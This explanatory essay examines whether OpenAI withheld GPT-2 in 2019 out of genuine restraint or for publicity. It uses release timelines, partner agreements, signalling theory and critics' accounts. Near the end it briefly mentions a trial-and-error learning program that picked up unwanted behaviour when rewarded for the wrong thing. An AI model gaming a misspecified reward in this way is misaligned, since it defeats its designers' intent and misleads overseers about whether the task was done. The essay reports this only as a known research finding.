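# Did OpenAI withhold GPT-2 in 2019 out of restraint or for publicity?

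## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and how it came to release it

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, a research group in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full version, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then published larger versions in steps, and released the full one on 5 November (the date given in Wikipedia's *GPT-2*). At that point OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

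Researchers disagreed about the decision from the first week. Some thought it was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Judging either view requires knowing what OpenAI had built, which parts it withheld, what reasons it gave, and whether it had always planned to publish the rest. OpenAI's later accounts of whether it had planned this do not match what it wrote in February.

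### The model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied the announcement, treat a passage x as a string of symbols s₁ to sₙ (words or pieces of words) and write its probability as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one symbol given all the symbols before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, until the model gives high probability to text that people wrote. To produce new text, the program picks a likely next symbol, adds it to the end and repeats the step with the longer string.

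GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To get pages of tolerable quality without reading them, the researchers collected only pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three "karma" (roughly, net votes of approval). They named the collection WebText.

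GPT-2's results were good by the standards of early 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI claimed that its samples were close to human quality and stayed coherent over a page or more. The company was fairly candid about the limits. A good sample took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed topic for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had also chosen the published samples by hand, though it thought they were not too unrepresentative. GPT-2 was weak compared with the models that later ran ChatGPT. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that anything longer than several paragraphs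 often turned into non sequiturs or gibberish.

Two other abilities were relevant to the fear of misuse. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree without any training on those tasks, though specialised systems still did much better. It could also be fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller body of text to fit it to one purpose. After OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, it could write product reviews for a given star rating and category, an ability that a dishonest seller could use to produce fake reviews.

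Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same text to see how size affected performance, and they called only the largest one GPT-2. All the models that OpenAI went on to publish one after another already existed in February.

### What it means to publish a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them can run and fine-tune the model on their own computers without the developer's knowledge or consent, and the developer cannot take them back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own machines and offer paid or free access through a service, where users send text and get text back. It can then monitor for abuse and cut off abusers.

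OpenAI (2024) gave an example of the difference in a comment to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Working with Microsoft, it had caught state-linked hackers using its later models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the models' weights had been public, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without any contact with the developer.

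In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial service through which it could offer GPT-2 and monitor its use. OpenAI called its interface to GPT-3, the next model, its first product, and began giving developers and researchers access to it only in June 2020. With GPT-2, it could publish the weights, keep them, or share them with people it trusted. Most large developers have since taken a middle course by offering a monitored commercial service, but OpenAI would have had to build a business first.

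When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published the paper, the weights of the smallest of the four models and the code for drawing samples from it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the WebText dataset. The next day, Howard (2019) observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that AI researchers were normally very open about sharing trained models. OpenAI published a portion of WebText in May, but Microsoft's model catalogue still lists the dataset as unreleased in its entry for *gpt2-medium*.

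### The reasons OpenAI gave, and the headline

People could already write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and send phishing messages. OpenAI's stated worry was that a model that wrote passable text on demand would make all of this cheaper to do at scale. It described these as uses it could imagine, and reported no case of anyone attempting them with a language model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), the company's own report on the episode, acknowledged that in February OpenAI had been unsure how best to characterise the risk.

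OpenAI's second reason concerned the research field more than the model. In its Charter, a statement of principles from the year before, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It presented GPT-2 as a possible early instance, and hoped the case would start a discussion of when AI researchers should hold results back, a question biologists and computer-security researchers had long discussed in their own fields. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore be useful practice even if the model itself posed little danger.

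OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model. It expected withholding only to limit how many could do so at first and to allow time for discussion. Whether it gained time depends on how quickly others built their own versions.

The announcement was tentative. OpenAI called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote of the decision, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security, where, as OpenAI later explained, researchers who find a flaw delay announcing it so that defenders can patch their systems. The term fits GPT-2 loosely, since there was no patch for the public's readiness to believe fluent text, and OpenAI named no event or date that would end the embargo.

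Most people encountered the story in a different form. On 15 February, the Independent published Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which repeated the attribution to the creators in its opening sentence. The Guardian's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, was softer because it used "may", and the Guardian's story also mentioned that OpenAI wanted more time to discuss the consequences.

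OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", or even the word "dangerous". The paraphrase has some basis, since an organisation that withholds something for fear of misuse has in some sense judged the risk too high. But it presents a provisional decision as a finding and omits OpenAI's doubt about whether the decision was right. A charge of exaggeration has to rest on what OpenAI wrote or on how it dealt with reporters, some of whom had access to a demonstration of the model.

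### Four releases in nine months

The table lists the releases, following the timeline in Solaiman and colleagues' report; the day in August comes from Wikipedia. Each model appears in the literature under two sizes because OpenAI first miscounted the parameters, as it admitted in a note to its code repository. The accuracy figures are Radford and colleagues' scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when people need a good deal of the preceding context to do so. The best earlier system had scored 59.2%, and people score above 95%.

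| Date (2019) | Parameters, first count | Parameters, recount | LAMBADA accuracy | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 46.0% | Paper, sampling code |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 55.5% | Sample outputs of all four models, part of WebText, a baseline for detecting machine-written text |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | 60.1% | First version of the report, template agreement for sharing models |
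| 5 November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 63.2% | Stronger detection model, updated report |

On this benchmark, the February model scored far below the full one, and the August model closed most of the gap. A single benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model writes propaganda, but going by these scores, the withholding seems to have had most of its effect in the first months.

The May update introduced two terms. The first, staged release, meant publishing successively larger versions of a model over time and reviewing the effects between steps. In deciding whether to release the 345-million-parameter model, OpenAI weighed, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the process needed, what misuse it had seen or could infer, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a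 model that capable. At each step, therefore, OpenAI considered how much a release would add to what others could do anyway, which is an easier test to meet than showing that the model is harmless.

The second term, partnership-based sharing, meant that OpenAI gave chosen research groups access to the unpublished models under a legal agreement. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They studied how readers respond to synthetic text, how extremists could use the model, what biases it has, and how well software can detect its output.

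According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the terms, a partner could use the model only for approved internal research and could not pass it on or use it commercially. It had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Only the partner's liability was unlimited. The arrangement let outsiders examine a model that the public could not have, but OpenAI chose which outsiders.

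In August OpenAI first said when it might release the full model. Its "current plan" was to do so "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model gave it reason to change course, and neither did. By November other groups had released larger language models, which changed the case for waiting. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give the research community a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

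### When the staged plan began

In that November post OpenAI wrote of "our original staged release plan". How original was it?

The February announcement neither mentioned nor described a staged release. OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model, and its only promise about the future was to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months." It did not promise to publish the model later, name any intermediate sizes, or set conditions for releasing the next one.

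OpenAI had evidently left open whether it would release the full model, and had not settled on a plan for doing so. In an early copy of the instructions in its code repository, from when only the smallest model could be downloaded, OpenAI said it was releasing only that model "for now" and had "not yet" released the full one. Near the end it wrote, "We are still considering release of the larger models."

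The plan appears in OpenAI's May update, in the present tense: "We're implementing two mechanisms to responsibly publish GPT-2". OpenAI also called the 345-million-parameter model the "next step" in staged release, which retroactively made the February model the first step. MIT Technology Review drew the obvious conclusion at the time, writing that OpenAI had "revised its stance".

On a charitable reading, "original" in the November phrase may mean only the plan as it stood before others released their own models, since the sentence is about models released since August. The report that OpenAI published alongside it is harder to read charitably. Solaiman and colleagues write there that "we chose a staged release process, releasing the smallest model in February", and that OpenAI adopted this process instead of releasing the full model that month. They also use the name GPT-2 for all four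 sizes, though in February it had referred only to the largest. OpenAI had first said that it was withholding GPT-2 and publishing a much smaller model, but under the new naming that smaller model was the first instalment of GPT-2.

The documents therefore suggest that OpenAI decided in February to withhold the full model without settling whether or when to release it, and followed a staged plan from May. Someone at OpenAI may have had the whole sequence in mind from the beginning, but OpenAI did not tell the public, so nobody outside could have held it to such a plan. This matters for the question of motive because a company that announces a nine-month delay gives up something limited and known in advance. In February OpenAI had committed itself to less than that, since it was free to publish the next week or never, and it may not have known how much it was giving up.

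OpenAI's later accounts simplify the story further, in different ways. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI wrote that it had "opted to experiment" with a staged release when deciding how to deploy GPT-2, and it quoted the definition it gave "at the time", which dates from May 2019. A year later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". The company explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump, so it made sense to practise by treating weak systems this way.

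Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and is an author of both the February post and the May update, objected in public. Nolan reports him as saying that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that it did none of this because it expected a sudden jump to AGI. His account of the increments fits the record from May onwards. The February post also supports his account of the reasons, since it covers only spam, impersonation and fake news and never mentions AGI.

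But the idea of practice dates back to at least August 2019. That month Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field which might one day build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. He was in effect describing a rehearsal for AGI, though he did not say whether AGI would come suddenly.

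## What would count as restraint against a developer's own interest

If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous systems, as Jack Clark suggested, then it took those dangers seriously, but it may still have benefited from withholding the model. The claim that OpenAI held back against its own interest is stronger, and it needs a definition of such restraint that the facts could fail to meet.

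### Four conditions

A developer that withholds a model shows restraint against interest if it meets four conditions:

1. Ability: it could have released the model.
2. Belief: it thought that releasing the model risked harm to other people.
3. Motive: this belief led it to withhold, so that it would have published a model it thought harmless.
4. Loss: withholding left it worse off on balance than publishing would have.

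OpenAI could have released the full model in February, since it already existed. It also had a habit of publishing its work. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code, and it released its first language model, GPT, with both code and weights.

The belief condition does not require certainty. Someone can think that a model will probably do no harm and still think the risk is too high. OpenAI's admission that it was unsure of its decision is therefore not evidence that it lacked this belief, and neither is a later discovery that few people misused the model.

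Motive is harder to establish, because organisations rarely act for a single reason. The earlier release of GPT helps a little, because OpenAI published that model in full, so something had changed by February 2019. OpenAI pointed to the quality of GPT-2's text, while a sceptic would look for a change in what OpenAI wanted.

The loss condition should compare withholding the full model with publishing it on the same day, alongside the same paper and the same striking samples. Reporters would have written about GPT-2 in that case too, so only the extra attention counts as a gain from withholding. Because restraint is a matter of motive, the relevant loss is the one the developer expected when it decided. A company that expected a loss but gained instead has still shown restraint. The actual results are evidence of what it could have foreseen.

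"Interest" here means money, staff, reputation and research position. It excludes the public good, though OpenAI might object that it had no such private interest, since it writes in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If the public good were part of OpenAI's interest, nothing it did for the public's sake could count against that interest.

Several other kinds of conduct look to outsiders like restraint against interest. A company may withhold a model because it fears harm, when it had little to gain from publishing it. The public benefits just as much, and such caution deserves no scorn, but it is poor evidence of what the company would do if it had more to lose by being cautious. A company that instead keeps its weights private so that rivals cannot copy them fails the motive condition, even if it also thinks the model is dangerous and says so.

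*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how states could reassure one another about AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and calls it credible if the other side believes the pledger will keep it. OpenAI makes such a pledge in its Charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could lose a great deal by keeping that promise, and it made no comparable promise about GPT-2.

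### Restraint and publicity together

Arguments about GPT-2 often treat any sign of publicity-seeking as evidence against restraint. The two can coexist, as the table shows.

| | Developer sought attention | Developer did not seek attention |
|---|---|---|
| Met all four conditions | It gives up a valuable release for fear of harm, then publicises the sacrifice to recover part of the loss | It gives up a valuable release and says little about it |
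| Failed at least one condition | It withholds a model because mystery makes headlines, or presents a costless precaution as a sacrifice | It quietly keeps a model private so that rivals cannot copy it |

A developer can fall in the top-left cell because whether to withhold a model and how to announce it are separate decisions. For example, a worried policy team may decide to withhold the model, while an eager communications team decides how to announce it.

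Attention is itself a gain, though. If a developer expects that gain to exceed everything it will lose by withholding a model, it has not shown restraint against its own interest, however sincere its fears. To judge whether OpenAI showed such restraint, we therefore have to compare the value of the publicity with the losses from withholding, and not only ask whether OpenAI liked the publicity.

### When an act reveals a motive

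Outsiders could observe what OpenAI did but not its motive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) laid the foundation for economists' account of when an act reveals something hidden about the person who performs it. An employer cannot tell how productive an applicant is before hiring, but can see how much education the applicant has. Spence argued that education is informative only if it requires less time, effort and money, combined, from productive people than from unproductive ones. If it requires the same from everyone, applicants facing the same wage offers all make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing.

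He gave a numerical example. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Obtaining y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2, and the education adds nothing to what either produces. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so no worker has a reason to get any amount except zero or y*. A less productive worker does without education if

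1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

A more productive worker gets it if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

If the employer sets y* anywhere between 1 and 2, only the productive workers get the education, and the employer is right to pay them more. If education instead cost both kinds of worker y, both would want it when y* was below 1 and neither would when it was above 1, so the employer couldn't use any requirement to tell them apart. Education works as a costly signal in the first case because it would cost workers who lack the hidden quality more than they would gain in pay.

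The argument carries over to a developer with a model that might do harm. Let c be what the developer loses by withholding the model and g what it gains, in headlines and anything else. A sincere developer also places some value, h, on the harm it prevents, and an attention-seeker places none. The attention-seeker withholds if g > c, and the sincere developer withholds if g + h > c. They act differently only if

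g < c < g + h.

The left half of that expression is the loss condition. Withholding reveals concern for other people only when it leaves the developer worse off, by a small enough amount that the developer accepts the loss out of concern. If the developer gains more than it loses, it will withhold whether or not it cares about other people, and observers can't tell whether it does.

This version assumes that both kinds of developer face the same gains and losses, and it leaves out reputation. Spence left reputation out deliberately, since his job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one. OpenAI expected to go on announcing models for years, which gave it a reason to be honest, because people who feel fooled will discount the next warning. But a developer seeking attention would want a reputation for responsibility as much as any other developer. Reputation therefore increases both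 the potential losses and the potential gains from withholding, and the theory does not determine which it increases more.

It also matters when the sender bears the cost of a signal and whether it can stop. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, divides costly signals into four kinds: public commitments that are embarrassing to break ("tying hands"), costs borne at the outset, costs borne later in instalments, and upfront costs that the sender can recover over time. OpenAI barely tied its hands, but the work it put into its partner agreements was a cost borne at the outset. The loss of users for the full model grew month by month, like an instalment cost, but OpenAI could stop the loss at any time by publishing the weights.

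Patell and Guest raise a further difficulty, which they call type shift. Standard signalling models assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but leaders can leave or change their aims, so an otherwise believable signal may not reassure anyone about the future. Patell and Guest have governments in mind, but companies can change too, and OpenAI announced a new corporate structure 25 days after it announced GPT-2.

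### An invented example

Some invented numbers make it clearer how much the headlines matter. Imagine 200 developers that each have a worrying model, of which 100 are sincere and 100 are attention-seekers. An observer who picks one at random should be 50% confident that it is sincere. Suppose sincere developers withhold such a model 80% of the time, and attention-seekers, who know that withholding makes news, do so 60% of the time. Then 80 sincere developers and 60 attention-seekers withhold. On learning that a developer has withheld its model, the observer should revise the probability that it is sincere to

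80 / (80 + 60) ≈ 57%.

That is a very small change. Now suppose that withholding brings no headlines, and attention-seekers do it only 10% of the time. The calculation becomes

80 / (80 + 10) ≈ 89%.

The sincere developers behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how tempting withholding is to developers who do not care about the harm. Some sincere developers may like headlines too, and would withhold less often without them. But even if their rate fell from 80% to 50%, the result would still be 50 / 60, or about 83%.

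Starting opinions also matter. If withholding a model could bring headlines, a sceptic who began at 20% would end at 25%, and an admirer who began at 80% would end at 84%. They would disagree almost as much after the announcement as before, though neither reasoned badly. This may partly explain why people who already distrusted OpenAI and people who already trusted it could both feel confirmed by the same decision in February 2019.

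Nobody has counted developers in this way, and real organisations mix the two motives. The example is useful mainly because it identifies the number to look for, which is how often a developer indifferent to the harm would have withheld GPT-2 anyway. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) explains why such numbers are hard to get. Education might signal ability, make people more productive, or help employers ration good jobs, and all three explanations can predict the same pattern of schooling and pay. Telling them apart would require seeing how productive the same people would be with different schooling or jobs. In OpenAI's case, the missing observation is what it would have done in February 2019 if withholding a model had interested no reporters. The best available substitute is an account of what OpenAI stood to lose and gain.

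### What withholding cost OpenAI

The best-documented burden on OpenAI was staff time. Solaiman and colleagues report "extensive negotiation" with prospective partners and conclude that no standard agreement would suit every case. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums for signs of misuse, consulted security experts and policymakers, and studied the model's biases and ways to detect its output. Nine of the report's fifteen authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. That is a noticeable share of a company that had about 100 employees in March 2019, although the report does not give the hours they spent. OpenAI might have done some of this work after an ordinary release too.

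OpenAI also benefited from the agreement, which required partners to give feedback on the model, send a final report on their main scientific findings and cite OpenAI's contribution. Withholding the full model meant OpenAI lost the benefit of public testing, but four partner institutions tested it and showed OpenAI their findings before publication.

Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces a debate in the field about publishing risky results to OpenAI's decision "and associated press". Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised the delay, as did Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build a copy of GPT-2. In *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), Varshney, Keskar and Socher called OpenAI's self-regulation "rather limited".

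We can only guess whether this annoyance harmed OpenAI in practice, and the decision may even have helped it with some people. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers that treats GPT-2 as a prime example of the controversy over publication, found that those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to want ethical review before publication. OpenAI had safety and policy teams to staff, so a decision that irritated many researchers could have appealed to the ones it most wanted to hire.

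OpenAI lost some adoption by withholding the full model, but the loss was limited because developers built on the smaller models. Solaiman and colleagues list a code-completion tool called Deep TabNine (the work of a former OpenAI intern), research on grammar correction at Grammarly, a writing interface from Hugging Face, chatbots, poetry and a text-based game. OpenAI gained a following through the models it had already published. Since it sold nothing, it lost some influence but no revenue when users went without the full model.

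Some of the losses that critics mention fell on people outside OpenAI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a case study by a researcher named Newman, who notes that a doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts in 24 hours, and could have done so sooner had OpenAI published the full model earlier. Newman adds that independent researchers find it harder to evaluate a model properly until they have all of it. These are good reasons to question the decision, but they count as a sacrifice by OpenAI only where it lost something too, for example if outsiders would have found flaws that its own staff and partners missed.

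### What OpenAI gained by withholding

In OpenAI's own report, Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early online discussion of misusing GPT-2 to media coverage of its first release. Any model that wrote so well would have drawn some of that coverage. But the headlines about danger depended on OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, so that decision must have added to the attention, though no one has measured by how much.

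OpenAI also gained an audience among policymakers. Its staff spoke about GPT-2 and the release decision at venues including Congress, and Clark gave a talk at the Global Engagement Center, a US government body concerned with foreign disinformation. In March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, hosted a discussion of publication norms, and in June they began a joint project on the subject. If OpenAI had simply posted the weights, its staff could still have given talks about language models, but they would have had much less to say about when to withhold one.

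Recruitment is an obvious motive to suspect, but it is difficult to prove. OpenAI ended its February announcement by telling readers excited about language models, and about "thinking through their policy implications", that it was hiring. This line may have been routine, since OpenAI's March announcement of a new corporate structure ends with a similar invitation. Still, good researchers were scarce enough to make any help in recruiting them worthwhile. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that leading machine-learning experts could earn seven-figure salaries, and that OpenAI had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

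OpenAI's founders had thought about announcements in this way. In December 2015 Elon Musk wrote to Sam Altman about the text that would introduce OpenAI: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. It shows that Altman, who was running OpenAI by March 2019, had heard the idea. It isn't evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2019, because Musk had left the board a year before GPT-2.

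OpenAI may also have gained a research lead. Withholding the training code and dataset as well as the weights made GPT-2 harder to copy. But OpenAI also published its method and expected some groups to succeed in copying the model, so if it was trying to protect a lead, it did so half-heartedly. It did not give protecting a lead as a reason in anything it published at the time.

Withholding GPT-2 also let OpenAI publish it later, whereas publication could not be undone. A developer that cared nothing about fake news but was unsure what its model might be worth would have had a reason to wait, though no document shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

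### What OpenAI needed in 2019

OpenAI had no product until GPT-3, so withholding GPT-2 neither protected sales nor sacrificed any. The company did, however, need capital.

OpenAI (2024), in a post about its dispute with Musk, says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. It had announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch in 2015, and Kahn still described that sum as its endowment in 2019. OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In December 2018, about two months before the GPT-2 announcement, Musk warned by email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

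On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors' returns were limited, in the first round to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the original non-profit, whose board kept control. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. OpenAI said it would concentrate on new technology and "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had built safe AGI.

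An investor in such a company has no sales figures to examine, so it has to judge whether the researchers are capable and whether the company's leaders can be trusted with what they build. The GPT-2 samples were evidence of the researchers' ability. Withholding the full model could have made investors trust the leaders more, or made the technology seem more powerful. Attracting investors is the most plausible commercial motive for publicity, given the timing.

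The link between the GPT-2 announcement and OpenAI's fundraising remains conjecture, and the timing supports it less than it first appears. OpenAI and Musk had agreed in late 2017, more than a year before GPT-2, that they needed a for-profit company. In an interview with Lazarus (2026), *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, Khosla Ventures founder Vinod Khosla traces his investment to Musk's refusal to follow through on a promised $1 billion. Khosla has an interest in how the story sounds, but OpenAI also says that Musk withheld funds during the 2017 talks. OpenAI named its investors 25 days after announcing GPT-2, so it had presumably been speaking to them before the announcement. It was looking for money throughout this period, so anything it announced would have fallen close to some stage of the search.

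Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July. Kahn reports that it received a significant minority stake and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. Microsoft's Azure also became the preferred cloud platform for OpenAI's research, so some of the money was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology. Kahn ends his summary of OpenAI's achievements with its text generator, praising the length and believability of the text without mentioning that OpenAI was withholding the full model. That is one reporter's judgement, and Microsoft's reasons may have been different, but it shows that the model could impress people without the drama over its release.

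OpenAI's releases after the deal are also evidence against the commercial-secrecy explanation. From July, OpenAI had a wealthy partner ready to help it sell what it made, and an unpublished model it might have licensed. It gave away the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full one in November. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 mainly to sell it later, it would probably have kept the model private. The evidence is weaker because others had released larger language models by November, which reduced the commercial value of keeping GPT-2 secret.

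### An older inclination to publish less

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that the public goods it provided "today" included publishing most of its research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less. OpenAI therefore had this reason before GPT-2 and did not invent it for the February announcement.

The same passage makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge. An organisation that has predicted it will become less open will at some point need a first case, and GPT-2 could serve as one even if the model was fairly harmless. OpenAI came close to saying so when it presented the decision as an early instance of what it had predicted in the Charter. If it would have withheld a safer model to set a precedent, then fear of what people would do with GPT-2 did not decide the matter, though setting a precedent might also have been a public-spirited aim.

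Sutskever and Musk privately favored becoming less open within weeks of OpenAI's founding. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that making AI open source might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post arguing this. Musk forwarded messages about it to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the emails from the court record of Musk v. Altman. Sutskever considered the blog post's scenario, in which AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that scenario, he reasoned, open publication would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. "As we get closer to building AI," he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built,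 and that it was fine not to share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup."

Sutskever added the qualification, in brackets, that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI quoted the email in the text of its 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected it to publish everything, but ended the quotation just before those words.

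The email supports both sides. Sutskever was writing to colleagues, so his worry about openness is more believable than it would be in a press release. He also co-wrote the February 2019 announcement with six others. If openness attracted researchers, as he thought, then withholding a model was a real sacrifice. On the other hand, he valued openness at least partly for what it did for OpenAI, and he expected its usefulness to run out. By 2019 OpenAI may have decided that it had. In that case withholding GPT-2 would have lost it few recruits, and the announcement could have made up for some of that loss by attracting people interested in policy.

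The Charter and the email don't show what OpenAI believed about GPT-2 itself. Sutskever feared that an unscrupulous group would use published science to build an unsafe and rapidly improving AI. The February announcement was about much more ordinary misuse, and someone could fear one without fearing the other.

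## The charge that withholding GPT-2 was a bid for publicity

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity almost as soon as it announced GPT-2. The next day Howard reported that academics who work on language processing had reacted mostly with hostility. They complained that the model was nothing special, and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to generate hype. Other complaints followed, and people tended to run them together. There were four:

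- OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in order to get headlines.
- OpenAI could foresee the headlines and did not prevent them.
- OpenAI overstated an ordinary advance.
- OpenAI used safety as cover for closing its research.

A reader can accept one of these charges and reject the others. An organisation that handles reporters carelessly, or thinks too highly of its own work, may still withhold a model because it fears harm. But if it withheld the model to get headlines, or because it already wanted to stop publishing, then fear of harm was not the deciding reason, and the decision fails the motive condition for restraint.

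### How reporters got the story

OpenAI emailed selected journalists before the announcement under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The Next Web, a technology news site that reconstructed the episode soon afterwards, called this a fairly normal way to announce research and said it was why so many stories appeared on 14 February. Nolan reports that OpenAI also gave a few outlets limited access to a demonstration version of the model.

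Researchers apparently had no access to the large model in February. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote on Twitter on 19 February that journalists had seen it but no researchers he knew of had, and he concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". OpenAI offered researchers only the smallest model that month, and it did not describe its partnerships with research groups until May.

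The embargo is weak evidence either way, because it gives reporters time to read a paper and call other experts, which can make coverage more careful. The choice of who got the demonstration is harder to explain. Letting reporters try the model was consistent with OpenAI's fear of what people would do with the weights, since a demonstration doesn't release them. But a demonstration for researchers would have been equally safe. OpenAI could have invited sceptical academics to try prompts for an afternoon, and they could then have told reporters how good the model was. It seems not to have done so, and its stated reasons don't explain why.

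OpenAI did tell reporters about its doubts. The Next Web reported that Jack Clark's email used the same language as the blog post, calling the release strategy an experiment and admitting that OpenAI was unsure about it. Someone who only wanted to cause alarm would probably have left that out.

### Whether OpenAI wanted the headlines

This charge is true only if OpenAI expected a model that seemed dangerous to get more coverage, wanted that coverage, and withheld GPT-2 in order to get it.

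Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip company NVIDIA, forcefully accused OpenAI on Twitter of using the danger as clickbait, according to *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019). Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, gave her some support in that post, which he published on his blog, Approximately Correct. The big news stories had coincided with OpenAI's own post, and he inferred that OpenAI had probably orchestrated them. He also thought OpenAI had a history of using its blog to push immature work into public view, often by playing up safety. His example was a New York Times story about a program that learns by trial and error. OpenAI had found, to the surprise of nobody in the field, that such a program learns unwanted behaviour if its designers reward the wrong thing.

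Even so, Lipton found it plausible that OpenAI's staff had read the fake articles their model produced and been genuinely worried.

Clark replied to Anandkumar that OpenAI was concerned about impersonation and fabricated news. He wrote to others that part of the idea was to have this argument in the open and find better approaches. He asked who should assess the risk of a model whose abilities nobody knows until they test it, and how.

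Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, offered a more candid defence in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, a blog post that the data-science site KDnuggets republished. He more or less concedes the first two premises. He writes that OpenAI clearly cared about public recognition and was soliciting stories, or it would not have given journalists access. He adds that a non-profit had even more to gain than other labs, because publicity could bring in donations. His "short answer" is that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI was mainly after influence and money.

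Lowe was willing to take OpenAI at its word because he knew many of the people involved. He disclosed that he had interned there from February to August 2017. That experience gives his judgement of their character some weight, but he also had friends there to defend, and he had left 18 months before the announcement.

Lipton's evidence supports the first two premises better than the third. If OpenAI could get into the New York Times with an unsurprising result, it did not need to withhold a model to get attention. It may have expected withholding GPT-2 to bring more attention, and the previous section described what it stood to gain from that. But OpenAI's habit of publicising all its work is weak evidence that it withheld this model for publicity.

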